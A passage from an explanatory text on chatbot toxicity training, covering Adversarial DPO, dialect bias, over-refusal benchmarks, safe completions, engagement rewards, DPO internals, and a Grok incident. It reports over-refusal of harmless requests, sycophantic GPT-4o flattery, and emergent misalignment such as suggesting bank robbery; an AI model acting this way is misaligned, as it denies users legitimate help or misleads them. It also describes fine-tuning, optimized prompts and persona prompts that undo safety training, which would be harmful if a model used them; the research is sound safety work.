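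Developers therefore have to label evasive replies, and searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to find them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared a search for typical refusal openings with the verdicts of two LLM judges on 7,664 prompts. The search gave a higher refusal rate than the judges for GPT-5 mini (32.8% versus 20.9%), because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave a lower rate for Claude Opus 5 (7.0% versus 11.5%), which words its refusals more conversationally.

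### Adversarial DPO

*Adversarial DPO* tries to reduce toxic replies without the evasiveness that ordinary DPO can cause. It first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ordinary conversations from Anthropic's preference data and about 8,000 conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that end in an unsafe reply. The unsafe conversations included a control token to signal that a toxic reply should follow. The resulting model acted as an ordinary chatbot unless the token was present, in which case it acted as an "inner toxic model".

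For each training prompt, the chatbot wrote two ordinary replies and, with the token added, one toxic reply. A larger Llama 2 Chat model marked one of the ordinary replies as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers dropped the prompt if the Llama model accepted both or neither. They expected the chatbot to learn more from toxic replies it could produce itself than from toxic replies from elsewhere.

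The loss adds a second term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)] + γ × [toxic log-ratio(chosen) − toxic log-ratio(toxic)])

A reply's toxic log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the inner toxic model. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this extra term. (The paper's printed equation has the toxic reply in the first bracket where its text describes the rejected one.)

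The best settings were β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. If the chosen and rejected replies have log-ratios of +2 and −1, the first term is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If the chosen and toxic replies have toxic log-ratios of +2 and −3, the second term is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The loss is then −log sigmoid(1.9) = 0.14. Raising the probability of the toxic reply would increase the loss even if the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies stayed the same.

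GPT-4 labelled the replies to 772 adversarial prompts and to prompts from Blended Skill Talk, the collection of friendly conversations. The first column also shows whether SFT included the toxic conversations.

| Training | Adversarial: coherent | Adversarial: evasive | Adversarial: toxic | Friendly: coherent | Friendly: evasive | Friendly: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Anthropic's original replies | 80.6% | 47.5% | 3.2% | – | – | – |
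| SFT without toxic data | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| SFT with toxic data | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| SFT without toxic data, then DPO | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| SFT with toxic data, then DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| SFT with toxic data, then Adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

In the researchers' main comparison, DPO cut toxicity on adversarial prompts to 0.1%, but 56.0% of the replies were evasive. With Adversarial DPO, 1.2% of replies were toxic and 33.9% were evasive. In friendly conversation, 81.5% of the DPO model's replies were coherent, compared with 98.0% for Adversarial DPO. The paper's text describes all toxicity rates after Adversarial DPO as below 1%, but its table lists the 1.2% rate.

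Those two models started from different SFT models, and the one behind Adversarial DPO was already less evasive. The fairer comparison is with DPO from the same starting point, which produced 0.2% toxic and 41.5% evasive replies. On 772 prompts, Adversarial DPO produced about 59 fewer evasive replies than DPO and about eight more toxic ones. In friendly conversation, 2.7% of its replies were evasive, compared with 10.9% after DPO.

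Coherence scores do not reliably indicate directness. On adversarial prompts, the most evasive model in the table was also the second most coherent. When a user who had just lost his job asked for help burning down his boss's house, the DPO and Adversarial DPO models both gave coherent replies. The DPO model replied that it needed to understand the question, while the Adversarial DPO model told him not to resort to violence and suggested talking to a friend.

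The researchers attribute DPO's evasiveness to the preference pairs. People prefer replies for many reasons at once, so the pairs don't show clearly what to avoid, and a noncommittal reply is a safe compromise. The toxic reply is a clear example of what to avoid.

Their training measurements suggest another explanation. They report a "KL divergence" on the chosen replies of −2.0 for DPO and 0.06 for Adversarial DPO. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so the figure is probably an average log-ratio. If it covers whole replies, DPO made the chosen replies about seven times less likely than before training. Much of the lost probability may have gone to evasive replies.

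These results come from one training run per method, and the researchers chose β separately for each method. They claim that Adversarial DPO preserves variety, but they didn't measure it. As with earlier control tokens, anyone who can insert this one might be able to bring back toxic replies.

### Dialects and subjects the model loses

Average quality can stay high while a model gets worse for particular groups of people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it as it wrote. The strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Yet when people rated how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent the models' writing was, no method differed from the original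 by more than 4%. The raters saw only what the model wrote, while the prediction test also covered text that it had become less able to write.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some kinds of text than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for the sentences about women. Predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, the dialect group used for comparison.

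*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that detoxifying a version of GPT-2 raised its perplexity more on text that used African-American English or mentioned minorities than on White-aligned English. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A steering method multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and the ratio reached nearly 400 under the highest setting of another method, whose strength could be adjusted.

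Xu, Pathak and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with the original GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. The workers consistently rated quality lower for African-American English, especially for staying on topic. One of the four detoxification methods was further training on non-toxic comments, which is close to SFT, so the problem isn't confined to steering and filters.

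The researchers trace the damage to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. A chatbot trained to avoid toxicity then also avoids the dialect and mentions of those groups. The researchers cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

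Human raters also agreed less with the Perspective toxicity classifier as detoxification became stronger. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, raters confirmed that every method reduced toxicity on average. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The researchers couldn't tell whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it or only worsen the side effects.

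Perspective and human raters also disagreed when prompts were compared by dialect. Even after strict filtering, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

Perplexity can also miss this kind of damage. The same study proves that an output filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can raise the loss per token of an n-token text by at most −(log ε)/n. If a filter wrongly rejects nine in ten 100-token texts about Muslims, the loss per token on those texts rises by at most 2.3/100 = 0.023, about 1% of the original model's average loss. Bias can therefore be severe even when the gap in perplexity is small, though a large gap is good evidence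 of bias.

Neither study used RL, but a biased classifier creates the same incentive in RL. Faal and colleagues trained their reward classifier to recognize identities, but PPO still raised perplexity on prompts about religion. *Lost in Moderation* found in 2025 that commercial services still had the underlying bias. Developers can test their chatbot by writing the same questions in two dialects, or about two groups, and having speakers of those dialects or members of those groups rate the replies.

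### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse any message containing a slur would not answer a user who asks what the slur means in order to avoid using it.

Jordan measured refusals by six models in August 2026. The first three tests in the table contain requests that the tests' makers labelled harmless, and StrongREJECT contains harmful requests.

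| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Over-refusal looks almost solved on XSTest but far from solved on FalseReject, which deliberately uses harder examples. *aiXamine* (2026), a collection of safety tests, found that most models accept harmless queries. However, two open models, GPT-120B and GPT-20B, did notably badly on OR-Bench despite doing well on aiXamine's other over-refusal tests.

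The table counts only refusals that the models wrote. Anthropic's separate input classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Users can't tell these blocks from the model's own refusals, but developers have to, because retraining the chatbot won't change what the classifier blocks.

Models that refuse few harmless requests often refuse fewer harmful ones too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of safe prompts and 81.3% of unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused the most of both kinds, including 90.85% of the unsafe prompts. But the trade-off varies between models. Gemini 3 Flash refused a third as many of the harmless prompts in FalseReject as Haiku 4.5 did, and almost as many of the harmful ones in StrongREJECT.

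Some refusals don't match the level of risk. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, models refused 20.0% of legitimate requests overall, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of the legitimate requests (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%). These requests have little to do with insults, but the results show that a high refusal rate doesn't prove careful judgement.

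### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It rewards good replies instead of correct refusals. Under the older method, a model learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then complied fully or refused. The new method's SFT examples include full answers, partial answers that leave out dangerous detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

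In RL, one reward model scores the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1. Another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. As an example with invented scores, suppose the user complains again about his lazy foreign neighbours. "Ha, so true" scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however much the user likes it. "I don't know what you mean" scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. The better reply, in which the chatbot apologizes, objects and offers to try again, might score 1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.9.

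Even when the safety score s and the usefulness score h are multiplied, a mildly insulting answer can score higher than a polite but less useful one. An insulting answer with s = 0.7 and h = 1 gets 0.7, while a perfectly polite one with s = 1 and h = 0.6 gets 0.6. If the developer wants no insults at all, the safety model has to score even mild ones close to zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on subjects including crime, sexual content and hate speech. Safe-completion training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless prompts and, overall, for clearly malicious ones, although among the malicious prompts it improved noticeably for hate speech and fell slightly for crime. Safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher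 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. In a human evaluation, which is a better check, reviewers who didn't know which model was which compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The evaluation left out hate speech, so the evidence on toxic replies comes only from automatic grading.

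*ALTSTEER* (2026) also adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. It does this by steering the model's internal activity, while keeping the model's existing decisions about what to refuse.

### Which non-toxic reply people prefer

People who judge replies to abuse tend to like polite refusals and don't much mind evasion. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) collected 2,441 replies to sexual harassment from voice assistants and chatbots. Crowdworkers rated from 0 to 1 how acceptable each reply would be in a workplace. The table gives the average rating for six kinds of reply.

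| Kind of reply | All harassment | Sexualized insults only |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.491 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.465 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 | 0.427 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.453 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.322 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.327 |

Ratings varied with the context and the rater's age. After sexualized insults, raters scored telling the user off higher than "I don't know". After sexual demands, they gave the highest scores to a reply that avoided a direct answer. Raters aged 18 to 24 ranked "I don't know" sixth out of twelve kinds of reply, and those aged 35 or over ranked it second. Raters over 45 disliked jokes far more than younger raters did.

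These raters were onlookers who didn't have to continue the conversation. Silence can be acceptable at work and still leave a user without help. Cercas Curry and Rieser themselves argue that the real test is how people respond when they are talking to the chatbot.

*Empathy Is All You Need* (2020) came closer to that test. Its 98 participants talked to chatbots that responded to insults, threats or swearing with avoidance, empathy or a counterattack, and the study favours empathy. But the researchers told participants to be abusive, and people who swear on instruction may not react like people who are angry.

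*Taming Toxic Talk* has the most realistic participants, since they had posted toxic comments of their own accord. In the first wave, 29% of conversations included hostility and 12% showed some self-reflection by the user. After the researchers revised the chatbots' approach, partly by making one version more conversational, hostility fell to 11% and self-reflection rose to 34%. The two waves involved different conversations at different times, so the new approach may not explain the whole change. Even so, how a chatbot objects probably matters as much as whether it does.

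Current models respond to abuse very differently. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a scripted user asked eight models for harmless help, such as debugging code, and became more abusive over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and never commented on the user's tone. Claude Fable 5 objected to the abuse in 47 cases and always offered further help, but did some of the work in only seven. Grok 4.5 continued the work in 44 cases.

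The study measured the models' behavior, not users' opinions of it, but it shows why a developer should score offers of help separately from actual help. Users are often angry because the chatbot made a mistake, and in those cases a corrected answer with a short objection is probably better than a polite offer to continue later.

### Rewards for engagement

A toxicity reward favours bland replies, and a reward for engagement counteracts this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested an engagement reward on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. They trained reward models on users' behaviour rather than raters' preferences. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. This isn't RL, but a developer could use the same score as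 the reward in PPO.

The researchers compared three versions with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so conversation length is a doubtful measure of enjoyment. Length also depends on more than the text, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Star ratings were less informative because 84.3% of rated messages already had the maximum of four stars.

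Irvine and colleagues don't report toxicity, but nothing in their reward discourages it. Suppose 80% of users who insult their neighbours keep writing after "Ha, so true" and 60% do so after an objection. A reward model that predicts whether users continue would then score the agreement higher. A quarrel would also earn a high reward if angry users stayed to argue. However, the same reward would penalize "I don't know what you mean" if it made people leave, which a toxicity classifier can't do.

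Combining the two rewards can therefore help, as long as the toxicity classifier takes the whole conversation as input. Otherwise, both rewards could favour replies such as "Ha, so true", even when they agree with a toxic message.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger. OpenAI said that changes including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept this tendency in check. Agreeing with a hostile user comes from the same tendency, although this failure involved flattery more than insults.

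### Choosing a model from a table of scores

Averaging the columns of a results table is a bad way to choose a model. In the adversarial results from *Adversarial DPO*, averaging the percentages of coherent, non-evasive and non-toxic replies gives 82.1 for SFT without toxic data and 78.5 for the same model after DPO. The SFT model ranks higher even though it gave about 36 toxic replies in 772 and the DPO model gave only one, because the two differ much more in evasiveness than in toxicity.

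A better procedure uses toxicity as a limit and quality to choose among the models that remain:

1. Before seeing any results, set the highest acceptable toxic-reply rates for adversarial prompts and for ordinary conversation.
2. Reject any model whose true rate could exceed either limit, allowing for the size of the test and the judge's errors.
3. Reject any model that is clearly more evasive or less coherent than the SFT model in ordinary conversation, or that has become worse for a particular dialect or group.
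4. Among the rest, choose the model with the fewest evasive replies to adversarial prompts. If two are close, have people talk to both without knowing which is which.

Suppose the limit on toxic replies to adversarial prompts is 2.5%. If we ignore the judge's errors, the true rate for Adversarial DPO could be as high as about 2.0%, so it passes. It also stays close to its SFT model in friendly conversation, while both DPO models become much more evasive than theirs, so the developer would choose Adversarial DPO. With a limit of 1%, Adversarial DPO fails the second step and the DPO models still fail the third. The developer should then train again, perhaps with a different β or γ, rather than raise the limit after seeing the results, which would defeat its purpose.

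An estimate of daily traffic helps in setting the limits. If a service receives a million messages a day, 9,000 of them hostile, and the test rates apply, adversarial DPO would give about 108 toxic replies to the hostile messages, compared with 18 for DPO from the same starting point. DPO would reply evasively to about 81,000 more of the other 991,000 messages than adversarial DPO would.

The toxicity rates in friendly conversation could matter even more. They are 0.1% for Adversarial DPO and 0.0% for DPO. At this scale, 0.1% is about 990 toxic replies a day, nine times as many as the hostile messages would produce. Before choosing between these two models, the developer should test both on many thousands more ordinary messages and have people check every reply that the judge flags.

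## Whether the reduction holds after training

A model's test scores measure how often one version of it gave toxic replies under one set of instructions. After release, a developer may fine-tune the model again, rewrite its instructions, give it a character to play or offer it in another language. Whether the reduction lasts through these changes depends partly on whether training removed the model's ability to write toxic text or only made such text less likely.

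### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the first neuron-level account of how DPO lowers toxicity. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers and updates that list in 24 layers. Much of each update comes from the layer's 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, and an activation, which depends on the text so far and sets how strongly the model adds that vector:

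update = activation₁ × vector₁ + activation₂ × vector₂ + …

The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, which gave them a direction representing toxicity. They picked out 128 neurons whose vectors point that way. One of these vectors makes swear words more likely, and another does the same for words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the swear-word vector while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative unfinished sentences.

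Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and deliberately toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, although the weights, including the toxic vectors, hardly changed. Tiny changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the inputs to the toxic neurons, which lowered their activations. DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. When the researchers altered a handful of the trained model's neurons, the score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it began, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

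In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree that the ability survives but find that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is a co-author. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of DPO's reduction this reproduced. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium and between 2% and 16% in three newer models.

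Most of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron pushes the text towards toxicity when its vector points towards toxicity and its activation is positive, or when its vector points away and its activation is negative. DPO weakened many of these pushes. It also strengthened many neurons with the other two combinations, which push away from toxicity. The table shows the cumulative share of DPO's reduction that Yang and colleagues' scores imply as each group of neurons is added.

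| Neurons set to their activations after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also vector away, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also vector towards, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Also vector away, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

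In Llama, most of the reduction came from strengthening the neurons that push away from toxicity, which the first account left out. The shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the groups. Some shares exceed 100% because the four groups include only the neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity, which were 52% to 58% of all neurons. DPO moved the rest slightly toward toxicity.

Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity without training, by shifting the activations of about half the neurons by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences then had less in common with the real continuations.

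Both teams suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model spreads the change so thinly, but neither tested this by training without the penalty. If they are right, the penalty protects fluency but also leaves the toxic ability in place. The evidence comes from models that continue text, and the toxicity was mainly swearing and insults, so we can infer little from it about how training stops a chatbot from replying "Ha, so true" to a bigoted remark.

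### Representation erasure

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the ability itself. Their method, REPO, uses the same pairs of harmless and toxic continuations as the DPO studies. It attaches a small classifier, called a discriminator, to the model's last layer. For each token, the discriminator guesses from the model's internal numbers whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. The discriminator trains to guess well, and the language model trains to make it guess badly:

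loss = α × (KL divergence from the reference model on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (discriminator's loss)

When the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.11. If the language model changes until the discriminator can only guess, that loss rises to 0.69 and, with α at 0.5, the language model's own loss falls by 0.29. The language model picks its next token from the numbers in its last layer, so if these look the same after a toxic opening as after a harmless one, it should continue both in the same way. The KL term keeps the model from ruining its harmless text to make them look the same.

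REPO changed the weights considerably more than DPO did, especially in the middle and later layers. In the plotted example, REPO changed the model's internal representations mostly at the toxic words, while DPO's changes were weaker and spread over the sentence. When the discriminator scored averaged stretches of text instead of single tokens, REPO lost this precision and its results got worse.

The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back. They fine-tuned the models briefly on ten toxic examples or on a larger set of harmless ones, searched automatically for prompts that would trigger toxic replies, and cancelled the average shift that detoxification had caused in the models' internal activity. The table gives mean Perspective scores on provocative half-sentences.

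| Condition | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Then fine-tuned on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Then fine-tuned on harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Then given optimized prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
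| Then internal shift cancelled | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO is only slightly better than DPO before any attack, but its reduction holds up better under attack. The difference is largest with optimized prompts, which made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model and had almost no effect on the REPO version. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's reduction in GPT-2 and 46% of DPO's. In Gemma, the same fine-tuning undid 16% of REPO's reduction and 25% of DPO's. Cancelling the internal shift in GPT-2 left the two methods nearly equal. "Erasure" is too strong a word for REPO's effect on GPT-2, because a model that had completely lost the ability to write toxic text should not recover so much of it from ten examples.

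REPO barely affected how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, and Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test stayed the same. But these are small models without chat training, and Perspective supplied all the toxicity scores. REPO also trains the model to make toxic and harmless text look alike in its last layer, which could make it harder for a chatbot to recognize an insult and object to it. Anyone who applies REPO to a chatbot should check that it still recognizes bigoted statements from users.

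### Transfer to other languages

Most preference pairs are in English, but many users write in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual or mainly English models with DPO on the same English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. They generated 25 continuations for each of about 1,000 toxic prompts, some translated by professionals and some written for a particular language. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

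The larger models improved less. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, went from 64.2% to 20.1%, and Aya-23, a multilingual model of the same size, went from 56.8% to 23.2%. The researchers attribute this to training the larger models with a method that needs fewer computing resources and changed under 2% of their weights. The larger models' text also became less varied, and all six models' text became less fluent by the usual measure.

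Transfer was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's original training data. It was strongest in close relatives of English such as Dutch and Spanish. Li and colleagues could partly predict the result for a language by testing how well the model's internal representations matched sentences in that language with their English translations. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. The test needs only a few hundred translated sentences, so a developer can easily run it before launching in a new language.

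To explain the transfer, the researchers identified 36 neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words in several languages. Suppressing them lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, which shows that the model uses some of the same neurons to produce toxic text in different languages. DPO also reduced these neurons' activations in every language, but it may not work mainly through them, because the researchers suppressed the neurons directly instead of setting them to their post-DPO levels. When Yang and colleagues set similar neurons in other models to their post-DPO levels, the change accounted for little of the reduction in toxicity.

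The study tested only languages that Perspective supports, so it covers none of the languages with very little online text, where transfer is probably worst. The researchers also didn't measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell. A chatbot might stop using slurs that have English equivalents but keep using one that only makes sense in Korea. The result also may not apply to other kinds of safety training. Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly, even to Chinese.

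### Further fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers can undo detoxification by accident, without a deliberate attack like those on REPO. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* tested this by fine-tuning six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The researchers made one pass through the data and trained only a small set of added weights, as many hobbyists and small companies do. A hate-speech classifier then labelled each model's replies to 2,400 prompts, nearly half of which were severely toxic.

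| Model | Before the maker's chat training | After it | After fine-tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, and the two that had been cleanest rose the most. The study offers two possible explanations. The models may have forgotten their safety training, in which case each should return towards its rate before chat training. Or they may have picked up habits from Dolly, in which case all six should end up with similar rates. The rates in the last column fit the second explanation fairly well, since they range only from 5.8% to 8.8%. Gemma 2B also ended up well above its original 5.0%, which forgetting alone can't explain. But the original rates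 were also close together, so the data can't show which explanation is right. Another possibility is that chat training had taught the models to decline or comment on a nasty half-sentence, and Dolly taught them to complete it.

The study also tested twelve popular variants that other people had made from these models. A variant's purpose was a poor guide to its toxicity. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, as expected. But a Gemma 2 variant altered to stop it refusing requests barely changed (0.6% to 0.8%), while a Phi-3 variant with no such stated aim went from 3.5% to 10.0%. On the severely toxic prompts, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for Chinese was more toxic than the original, and one tuned for German was less toxic.

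Adding safety examples to the new data may prevent some of this, as mixing changes of subject into friendly conversations did for BlenderBot.

### Personas from instructions and from training

A chatbot's toxicity can change without further training. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports an early demonstration with that year's ChatGPT. The researchers used the system prompt, the developer's instructions that apply throughout a conversation, to tell the chatbot to speak exactly like a given person. They tried 90 personas and had the chatbot write on 123 subjects, including groups defined by race or gender. Depending on the persona, it was up to six times as toxic as by default, and it targeted some groups more than others. The weights stayed the same, so the default rate was a poor measure of what the chatbot could produce. Current models may respond very differently, but the test is just as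 useful now.

Training can also bring out an unintended persona. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by suggesting bank robbery to a user who asked for ways to make money quickly. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

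To find out what had changed, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. One feature that stood out was most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

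Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original training text. Some of these characters typically give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like them in general, including in their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the source of these features. The closest matches included recurring stories about villains and domination.

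Despite the feature's name, neither study measured toxic replies as defined here. Wang and colleagues counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a polite reply that recommended robbing a bank would count. The finding also doesn't explain the Dolly results, because Dolly's answers weren't deliberately wrong. But it does suggest that a developer should check fine-tuning data for bad advice as well as insults.

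The feature may also serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still passed the misalignment test. The model started failing when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 small training steps on correct code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. This is encouraging for a developer who catches the problem, but it is also more evidence that a small amount of training can make a model better or worse.

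### Grok in July 2025

The best-known recent failure of this kind in a released chatbot occurred on 8 July 2025, when Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic comments, some praising Hitler. In its first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it.

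xAI gave a fuller explanation that weekend, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Late on 7 July, an update to the code around the model had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. According to xAI, one of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and the update made Grok echo extremist views in the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. The company said that the underlying language model was not the cause. It deleted the old code, reworked the system and began publishing the system prompt. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had meanwhile said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

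These explanations call for different fixes. If the instructions caused the problem, removing them is enough. If Grok was too compliant, its training also needs fixing, because a model that resists hostile instructions would have done less damage when given the same ones. Both explanations can be true, since training can make a model's toxicity depend more on its instructions, as it did with InstructGPT.

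A developer can separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the new instructions by testing the old and new weights with both sets of instructions. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| New weights | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The new instructions add 3.5 percentage points with the old weights but only half a point with the new weights. The new training therefore removed most of the harm the new instructions could do. A test under the old instructions alone would have shown no benefit from the training. Developers of chatbots that answer public posts, like Grok, should also run all four tests with extremist posts in the input.

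### When to test again

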